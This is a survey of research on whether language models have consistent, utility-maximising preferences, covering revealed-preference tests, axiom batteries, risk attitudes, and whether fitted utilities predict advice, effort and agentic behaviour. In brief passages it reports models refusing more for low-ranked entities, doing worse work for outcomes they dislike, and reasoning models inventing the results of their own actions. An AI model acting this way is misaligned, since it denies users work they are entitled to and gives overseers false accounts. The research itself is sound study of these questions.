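Fitting a utility function to a model's answers starts by assuming that one exists and then measures how far off it is. A researcher can also work from the other end and look for choices that no utility function could produce. Two choices can be enough, as Maurice Allais showed. In a version with dollars, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

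| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A and then D. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing A over B means that u($1m) is greater than 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m), so 0.11 · u($1m) is greater than 0.10 · u($5m). Choosing D over C means that 0.10 · u($5m) is greater than 0.11 · u($1m). These two inequalities contradict each other, whatever the person thinks $5 million is worth.

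The answers violate independence because the two choices differ only in the part that both options in each choice share. A and B both contain an 89% chance of $1 million, while C and D both contain an 89% chance of nothing. In each choice, the remaining 11% goes either to a certain $1 million or to a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. Independence requires the agent to rank those two the same way whatever the other 89% pays. People who choose A and D seem to care that A removes all risk, which is a feature of the whole lottery and not of any one outcome.

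A finite set of answers cannot show that an agent violates continuity. Suppose an agent refuses any extra risk of death, however small, for any sum of money. This violates continuity, but a utility function that makes death bad enough will fit every answer the agent has given. To rule out every such function, an experimenter would have to keep offering smaller risks forever.

### Choices from budgets

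In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models with theorems from revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that analyzes finite records of choices. The simplest theorem applies to purchases. An experimenter gives the agent a budget and a list of prices, records what it buys, and repeats this with new prices.

Suppose the agent has $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's basket for $8 and had $2 left for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, each basket must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

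The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this pattern and longer versions of it. A basket x is directly revealed preferred to y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that, whenever x is revealed preferred to y, x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with every good accounts for all of them.

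GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also devised an efficiency index. To compute it, we count a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. Roughly, the agent's choices are consistent if we allow it to waste a fifth of its money.

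Andrews points out that the index can give inconsistent choices a perfect score. Suppose the rejected basket had cost exactly $10 on Monday, while Tuesday's figure stayed at $8. The choices would still violate GARP, but lowering e even slightly below 1 removes Monday's comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem if the agent always spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have probability zero.

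Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Andrews reports that the average index was above 0.997 in each of four domains (risk, time, social preferences and food), higher than for people in comparable experiments. The tests used two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which limited the opportunities for inconsistent choices. An agent that always spends half its money on each good would also get a perfect score, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities and so never violate GARP. And the utility function in Afriat's theorem covers baskets, not lotteries, so even a perfect score is no evidence about independence.

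### Beliefs and utilities together

Savage's theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities, but it requires the agent's preferences between all possible acts. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito worked out what finite data must look like if an agent maximises expected utility using one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money. In their setup, an experimenter sells claims that each pay $1 if a particular state of the world occurs, such as rain, and the agent divides a budget among them.

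For example, suppose the rain claim costs 60 cents and the dry claim 40 cents on Monday, and both cost 50 cents on Tuesday. If the agent holds more rain claims and fewer dry claims on Monday than on Tuesday, it has favoured rain more on the day when rain claims were relatively expensive. A strong belief in rain can't explain this, because the agent held the same belief on both days.

The general condition covers any list of pairs of payoffs in which the left-hand payoff is larger than the right-hand one. Each state must appear equally often on the left and on the right, and so must each occasion of choice. The product of the price ratios, left over right, must then be at most 1:

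Π p(left) / p(right) ≤ 1

In the example, the pairs are Monday's rain payoff with Tuesday's, and Tuesday's dry payoff with Monday's. The product is (0.60/0.50) × (0.50/0.40) = 1.5, so the agent fails the condition. The condition works because an agent that maximises expected utility buys each claim until the state's probability times the marginal utility of money in that state is proportional to the claim's price. When every state and every occasion appears equally often on both sides of the pairs, the probabilities and the factors of proportionality cancel, leaving only the marginal utilities. With a concave utility function, these are never higher at a larger payoff.

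Echenique and Saito proved that this condition is also sufficient, so if the data satisfy it, suitable probabilities and a suitable utility function exist. A linear program can check the condition. Andrews adds a graded version that ignores comparisons between nearly equal payoffs, and says that nobody appears to have run such a test on a language model. The nearest evidence he cites is unfavourable: Yamin and colleagues found in 2026 that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their decisions.

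A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and trades at those prices. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability measure fits the agent's numbers.

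Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used Dutch books to exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps to exploit their intransitive preferences. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. If that works, a deployed system could be safe from sure losses even though the network inside it is not, and testing the network alone would not show this.

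### A battery for the four conditions

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest direct test so far. The researchers wrote separate questions for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, each of which could be answered "A", "B" or "Indifferent". They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, and compared those that write out their reasoning before answering with those that answer at once.

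- For completeness, a model saw each pair of options in both orders, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. Declaring the options incomparable counted as a violation, and so did changing the answer with the order.
- For transitivity, it compared three options two at a time. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth at the cost of a life, and staying silent at the cost of a life.
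- For continuity, it chose between a certain $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
- For independence, it chose between two lotteries, and then between the same lotteries after each had been mixed with a third.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and that using them in economic or game-theoretic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

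The comparison is informative about reasoning, but the questions are easier than the names of the conditions suggest. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain, so it can answer the continuity questions by noticing that a 50% chance of $30 and a 50% chance of $10 average $20. The published independence question offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise either way. Anyone who prefers more money to less would take the $30, including people who choose A and D in Allais's problem. These questions measure whether a model can follow an instruction and compare numbers. The experimenters would have to drop the instruction and offer choices like Allais's to find out whether the model shares the human attraction to certainty.

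The continuity test also detects violations of independence rather than continuity. An agent fails if it prefers the gamble at one chance of $30 and rejects it at a higher one. An agent that accepted the gamble only when $30 was certain would violate continuity but still pass, because it would switch only once, at the last step.

Allowing a model to answer "Indifferent" makes completeness harder to test. In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B was choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Its reasoning went back and forth about interest rates and concluded that it couldn't tell without knowing them, and it then answered "Indifferent". That looks more like having no view than like finding the options exactly equal. A follow-up question offering $106 tomorrow instead of $105 could have helped to tell the two apart.

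### Money, losses and urns

Tak and colleagues then studied Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reasoning switched on and without telling it what to maximise. They offered it a choice between a guaranteed sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payout was 5% to 15% higher or lower than that sum. The model switched sharply from the guaranteed sum to the gamble when the gamble's average payout rose above the guaranteed sum.

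They used the answers to estimate how the model valued money and how it treated probabilities. If the utility of x dollars is x^ρ, an exponent ρ of 1 means that every extra dollar adds the same utility, and a lower ρ means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The estimated ρ was close to 1. The model also weighted probabilities close to their stated values, whereas people typically overweight small chances. In coin tosses with wins and losses between $5 and $14, the model showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to demand, say, a possible win of $20 before risking $10.

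On these questions, the model behaved almost exactly as if it were maximising expected money. With reasoning switched off, models often barely responded to the difference in average payout, and several were more willing to accept a coin toss when the possible loss was larger. Tak and colleagues reasonably interpret that as a failure to understand the task rather than a preference for losing.

The exception was an apparent dislike of unknown probabilities. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, another held 50 balls in an unstated mixture, and drawing red from either paid the same prize. Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the urn with the known mixture, and most of the other models did so more consistently than people typically do.

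This does not rule out simple tie-breaking. A model with no information about the second urn may reasonably give red a 50% chance there too. The urns are then equally good, and the model loses nothing by always picking the known one. Tak and colleagues randomised the order of the urns, which rules out a habit of picking the first option but not a habit of picking the familiar one. A model might also give red a lower chance in the second urn, which would make the known urn strictly better. If the model still chose the known urn when the second paid slightly more, that would rule out tie-breaking. If it did so both when red won and when black won, no single probability of red in the second urn could explain its choices, and it would violate subjective expected utility.

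A less prominent result looks worse for consistency. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the most it would pay for ordinary objects such as a mug or a notebook, and for the least it would accept to sell them. On average it would pay $7.89 but sell for $5.17. Human sellers, by contrast, usually ask for more than buyers offer, which loses them trades but not money. A trader who sold this model an average object at its buying price and bought it back at its selling price would make $2.72 a round. Other descriptions of the sale lowered the selling price further, to $4.13 when the object was an unexpected gift that someone wanted to buy, and to $3.84 when the model wanted to get rid of it. Nobody carried out these trades, but the stated prices suggest that a model can do near-perfect arithmetic on gambles and still be vulnerable to an elementary money pump.

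### Preferences in the token probabilities

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures how strongly an open model leans towards one of two answers directly from the network's scores, which is faster than sampling many answers. The model must answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and the study reads the scores, called logits, that the network gives to every possible next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds of one token over the other, at the standard sampling setting. For closed models, the study estimates the odds from repeated answers.

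The options were investment portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations, a measure of risk, of 10% to 55%. The study models the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ as

V = μ − β · (μ² + σ²)

and the log-odds of choosing one portfolio over another as κ times the difference in V. A positive β means that the model is risk-averse. κ measures how sharply its choices respond to value.

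All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Differences within this range can change which portfolio a model is likely to pick. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 9% with a standard deviation of 25%. The formula ranks the safer portfolio higher if β is above 0.0053. Qwen3-14B, with a β of 0.0033, should pick the riskier one about 67% of the time, while Gemma 2 9B, with a β of 0.0079, should pick the safer one about 59% of the time.

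The study also scored the models on several conditions, after averaging out position bias for most of them. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Every model also passed the continuity test, which gradually changed one portfolio into another and checked whether the preference reversed along the way. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o.

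Scores were much lower for the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires the odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both. The study does not test the independence axiom of the expected utility theorem, which is a different condition. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, the score that a fifteenfold change in the odds would produce. But the score partly reflects how decisive a model is. Gemma 4 has the highest κ of the twelve models and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, so the same small change in value moves Gemma 4's odds much further. When the researchers trained three copies of a model to have the same β but different values of κ, the score fell from 0.948 at a κ of 1 to 0.496 at a κ of 4.

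Position bias affected actual choices only when the options were close. In the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, the seven open models never chose the same position again after the options were swapped. They did so in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of comparisons where the options had nearly equal value.

All twelve models had finished post-training, so the study can't show at what stage the risk aversion appeared. It does show that later training can change it. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new menus, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These misses are tiny, but the study's standard errors put both targets outside the 95% confidence intervals, contrary to what the researchers report. Because the fine-tuning directly penalised position bias and several kinds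 of inconsistency, the result shows that developers can train a model to have a consistent attitude to risk, but not that ordinary training does so.

### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ on risk, but the four conditions allow both. Qwen3-4B maximises expected money, while all twelve models in the portfolio study give up some expected return for safety. Maximising expected money is the special case in which utility is proportional to money. The same agent could even value every dollar equally when playing for $50 but value each extra dollar less when investing its savings.

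A simpler explanation is that the model applies whichever familiar procedure fits the question's format. A question with a prize and a percentage looks like a probability textbook exercise, which is solved by multiplying the two and comparing the results. When a question gives an expected return and a standard deviation, it looks like a finance exercise about weighing return against risk. The expected return is already given, so only the trade-off is left to calculate. A model that had learned both procedures but had no attitude to risk would produce both sets of results.

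A model that evaluates money gambles by multiplying dollars by percentages will satisfy independence on all of them, but it may not do so on gambles over kayaks or elections, which give it no dollar amounts to multiply. Whether a model has a preference or only follows a procedure like this one makes no difference when predicting its answers to similar questions, but it matters when the outcomes have no stated price. Tests on such outcomes, like the lotteries used in utility fitting, are therefore better evidence of a general pattern than tests on sums of money.

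The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning. In the portfolio study, the researchers told four models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows β with and without the explanation, and the advantage of being listed first in percentage points of expected return (the estimated position bias divided by κ).

| Model | β, answering at once | β, after reasoning | First-place advantage, at once | First-place advantage, after reasoning |
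|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

κ rose in all four models, so reasoning made their choices more decisive. But it made position bias larger in every case, and in Qwen3-8B it reversed the direction. It also moved two models towards risk neutrality and two away from it. Tak and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning improved compliance on a battery where changing the answer with the order counts as a violation.

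The difference may come partly from the models, since Tak and colleagues used ones trained to reason at length, while the portfolio study mostly asked ordinary chat models to explain themselves. The type of question probably matters too. Reasoning helps a model find the correct answer when there is one, such as which gamble pays more on average, but when the answer depends on taste, the model can start from whichever option comes first and argue for it.

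Wording has a similar effect. The portfolio study repeated its questions with the options in a compact list and then with neutral synonyms. For Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell sixtyfold in the compact version, from 0.0091 (strong risk aversion) to 0.00015 (almost none). This large change in the fitted preference reflects a very small change in behaviour, because the model is nearly indifferent between the options. For the 6% and 9% portfolios described above, the fitted formula gives the safer one a 52% chance of being chosen under the original wording and 49% under the compact one.

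### One prompt, one persona or one model

Tak and colleagues either told Qwen3-4B to play someone feeling an emotion or added a vector associated with the emotion to its internal activations. The model almost never gambled when told to act even mildly afraid. When told to act angry, it took more gambles, including some that paid less on average than the certain sum. Adding a fear vector had a more gradual effect. As the vector grew stronger, the exponent ρ fell from about 0.95 to 0.8, and the smallest win for which the model would risk $10 rose from about $10 to about $15.

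Compliance with the four conditions fell only modestly under either method, though stronger emotions reduced it more. So the frightened persona is mostly a consistent chooser with a different utility function. If we pool its answers with those of the angry persona, no single function fits. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Some personas may therefore be less consistent than the default one, as well as different from it.

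Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because there is no clear reason why a grocery shopper and a pension manager should want the same things. But he counts contradictions between paraphrases of the same question as real violations. This distinction seems right, because a new role, unlike a paraphrase, gives the model a reason to choose differently. By that standard, the evidence for consistency is good when the questions share a single template about money and weaker when the wording varies.

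In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that a system that predicts text cannot be fully consistent across separate prompts, because picking the most likely answer is different from picking the best action. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". Those probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always outputs its most likely answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein argues that choices between actions similarly produce cycles, which a trader can exploit to take money from the model repeatedly.

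A model's answers can form a cycle if it is uncertain which ranking is correct. If it gives each company board member's ranking a one-third chance of being correct, its most likely answers form the same cycle as the board's majority votes. The portfolio results suggest that this pattern of uncertainty is uncommon when the options are simple, since several models produced no cycles.

Goldstein allows that the argument may not apply within a single conversation, where the model's earlier answers are part of its input. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts for only one conversation. The distinction matters for exploitation because an agent can avoid some money pumps by remembering what it has turned down, and a model can do this only for offers in its context. Suppose a trader sold Qwen3-4B a mug and then offered to buy it back for less.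 The model could compare the two prices if both offers came in the same conversation, but not if the trader opened a new conversation for each offer.

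## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do

A utility function fitted to a model's A-or-B choices helps predict its other behavior only if that behavior follows the same ranking. In a first test of this, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one, and let it answer in its own words. They then checked whether the option it named had the highest fitted utility. In the paper's first version, the largest models named their highest-utility option in just over 60% of the questions, and this share rose with MMLU score (a correlation of 87.3%).

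The chance level depends on the number of options. A model picking at random would name its top option 50% of the time with two options and 5% of the time with twenty. If the model could choose from a whole museum, 60% would be far above chance.

However, random picking is a weak alternative explanation, because a model that knows which paintings are famous will probably name a famous one however the question is put. The utilities of capable models resemble one another, so a useful control would be to check how often one model's utilities predict another model's answers. If they predicted those answers nearly as well as the model's own utilities do, the result would mostly reflect shared knowledge of what people value. Part of the upward trend could also come from weak models naming things that aren't on the list. The test also compares one kind of answer with another, since no real painting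 was at stake.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences predict the advice they give. They measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations and, in separate conversations, asked the models which of two entities a user should give to. The advice closely followed the preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

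Preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. The researchers gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no reading questions and told them that correct answers would win the user money to donate to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred entities. The models also used software tools to work through 53 general-assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges. The researchers found no significant effect in any model on these tasks, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

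Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences whenever a user needs a task done, or that the preferences may be learned associations that never worked as goals. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could still affect behavior where helpfulness has less influence. The results fit both explanations, but they also show that the effect weakens as the task becomes less like the original question. "Which should I give to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?", whereas answering a reading question correctly is a different task. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings.

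### Preferred outcomes as incentives

An agent that wants an outcome should work for it when its effort can bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The researchers left out the most capable models of the time because of cost, and newer ones have since appeared.

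They first fitted utilities in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. Within each religion, nationality or species, utility also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, so these fits had hardly any reversals like the one that ranked $600,000 above $800,000.

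The researchers then offered the outcomes as incentives. A prompt might announce an essay competition and promise that, if the model's essay won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt set the same essay but promised a different outcome. One of the two outcomes came from the top third of that model's ranking in the domain and the other from the bottom third. The models also wrote abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work, in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

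If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the judges should have preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome. The researchers ran three further comparisons to test whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work. The win rates exclude ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
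| An appeal to make the greatest possible effort, against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome clearly improved it in none. The top of the interval for preferred outcomes is 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the appeal. The appeal also made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added less than 2 words.

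### Weak incentives, full effort and disbelief

Comparing what a model does for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes isn't enough to show whether its fitted utilities predict its behaviour. Suppose extra care would raise a model's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. An expected utility maximiser takes the extra care if a tenth of the utility it gains by winning exceeds the utility it loses by taking care. If it loses none, it will try as hard to save one jellyfish as to save 60 pandas, and the judges will see no difference.

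The appeal for effort rules this out, because the models did better work when told to try harder. They did no better when success would bring about an outcome they ranked highly. Work done for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of its comparisons with work from the prompt that lacked the appeal, which is no better than chance.

The researchers found no reliable increase in the win rate as the difference in utility between the two outcomes grew. They should have found one if the only problem had been weak incentives. The models also did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with no prize. The one exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in utility, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, traces this to policies. The models seem to have done worse work for the policies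 they ranked lowest. So strong dislike may affect the models' work even though liking does not, which would fit the result for harmful outcomes.

Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The researchers also tested the models on mathematics and programming problems. On one programming benchmark, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no outcome attached. But these figures are weak evidence, because telling the models to try harder didn't improve their scores on such benchmarks.

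A reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the sponsor was fictional. The reply was that harmful outcomes, such as funding for bioweapons, changed the models' work in the same competition format, and that when the models wrote out their reasoning, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the promise at face value. The change in their work shows that the models took in the sponsor's promise, but not that they believed it. Post-training could teach a model to respond badly to any mention of bioweapons, even in fiction. The written reasoning is better evidence, although a model can doubt a story without writing that down.

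The experiments support the conclusion that a high fitted utility doesn't make these models work harder. The post goes too far when it concludes that troubling preferences found by A-or-B questions are "likely not a safety concern", because a model that recommends donations according to its ranking can affect where money goes without working harder for the causes it prefers.

### Random and systematic errors

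A model's conduct can also depart from a utility function because it is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They usually collected at least 30 responses to the same question and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 and one that alternates between 8 and 12 both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error comes entirely from bias and the second's entirely from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version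 of this split for probabilities.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Some of this is because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into shorter and longer halves, the longer attempts had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate. Allowing the models more reasoning, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share in all but Sonnet 4. Perhaps when an attempt runs unusually long, the model's reasoning has often gone astray.

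Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share of errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The random share can rise even when random error falls. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the random share grows from 40% to 75%.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

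Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They used tasks with known correct answers, and they believe the training objective had no serious fault. They acknowledge that if the objective is faulty, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. An agent with a steady goal can also produce erratic results. If it takes the right action 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief rather than an unwanted goal.

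When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's responses, variance (the random part of the error) fell in proportion to the number of responses, and bias stayed the same. Utility fitting similarly combines twenty answers to each question. The fitted function therefore describes the model's typical choices, but an agent often acts only once and may be unable to undo what it did.

### Pursuing a goal that someone else sets

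Researchers can separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average return on a task, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R* is the return the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimated R* by testing each ability separately.

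In one task, the model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a block, and used its errors to simulate how tall its towers should be. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation gives 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

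Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of the job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The score is calculated as if combining the parts of a task needed no further ability, so some of the shortfall may reflect limited skill at managing a longer task. The researchers queried the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore out of date, but the method still applies.

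Watching an agent may also be misleading if the agent is wrong about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate to a goal on a grid with obstacles. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and examined its internal activations. The activations contained a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves broadly fitted that map, so a move that looks aimless on the real grid may make sense on the agent's inaccurate one. An observer who assumed that the agent saw the grid correctly would infer the wrong goal.

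### One function for answers and another for actions

Decisions under uncertainty allow a closer comparison between what a model says it values and what it does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to three models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each case, they asked the model for the probability p that the patient was ill. They separately asked it to diagnose illness, diagnose no illness or defer the decision. They then fitted the utilities that best explained its decisions.

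Suppose missing an illness has a utility of −4, a false alarm −1, deferring −0.5 and a correct diagnosis 0. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected utility is −4p for diagnosing no illness and −(1 − p) for diagnosing illness. A model that maximises expected utility will diagnose no illness if p is below 12.5%, diagnose illness if p is above 50%, and defer in between.

The costs inferred from each model's decisions correctly predicted 61% to 82% of those decisions, depending on the model. The costs that the models reported when asked predicted 24% to 60%. The inferred costs should have some advantage, since the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, and in some settings the models almost always deferred, which is easy to fit. For Llama, the best self-report did nearly as well as the inferred costs, but for GPT-5 at its lower reasoning setting, it predicted 28%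 of decisions, compared with 82% for the inferred costs.

Adding a probability to the prompt made decisions more consistent, with matches of 85% to 100%, but it also changed the inferred utilities. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become less desirable. This happened even when the added probability was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation, which gave it no new information about the patient.

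Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) made a similar comparison using games and recent open models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen questionnaire-style tests and three games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. From each, they estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment.

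In one game, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. If each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. A player that cares only about the two payoffs should therefore contribute if it values its partner's payoff more than half as much as its own.

The weights estimated from the questionnaires did not consistently predict how the models played, but fitting a model's behaviour in one game did help predict its play in the others. Part of the difference may be due to how the models plan. The games lasted up to five rounds, and the fits for them allowed for short-sightedness and a habit of repeating moves, which one-off questions can't measure. Still, the transfer between games suggests that choices in one strategic setting can predict choices in another better than answers about values do.

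More specific questions might narrow the gap. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier studies compared models' behaviour with broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict their behaviour much better. The incentive experiments asked the models only whether they preferred saving 60 pandas to another outcome, not how hard they would work to save them.

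A model's answers to a questionnaire may fit one utility function and its actions as an agent another, even if the model satisfies all four consistency conditions in each setting. For example, it might rank pandas above cockroaches whenever someone asks, yet give no weight to either when it writes essays. An analyst could fit both patterns with a single function by treating "pandas saved, as an answer" and "pandas saved, by winning a competition" as different outcomes. But the utility of the first would then give no information about the utility of the second, so the analyst would still have to watch the model at work to learn what it does there.

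## When in training consistent preferences appear

Studies that fitted utility functions to language models' choices, or tested the models against the axioms, relied almost entirely on models that had finished training. Their results are evidence about whether training makes agents consistent, but not about whether it does so early. "Early" could mean that small, weak models are already consistent, that a model becomes consistent after a small share of its training steps, or that pretraining makes a model consistent before post-training begins.

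Consistent preferences could appear in weak models, within the first few steps of a training stage, or during pretraining, and any of these could be true without the others. A large model might become consistent in the first hour of post-training, which is early in that stage but late in its training as a whole, while small models never become consistent. If weak models are consistent, researchers can study the property before it is dangerous. If a model becomes consistent within a few steps, developers have little time to influence its preferences first. If consistency comes from pretraining, changes to post-training may do little to prevent it.

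### Model size is not training time

Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit more capable models better, but they compared only finished models, so their result doesn't show when in training the fit improves. For example, if a small model's utilities predict 70% of its choices and a large model's predict 90%, the large model could have reached 90% after the first hundredth of its training or only in the last hundredth.

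A small finished model may be a poor stand-in for a large one partway through training. Both predict text less well than the finished large model, but the small model has been through all of its training, including post-training, and the half-trained large one has not. The substitution would work if consistency depended only on capability, but Tan and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge differed greatly in decisiveness, which suggests that it does not.

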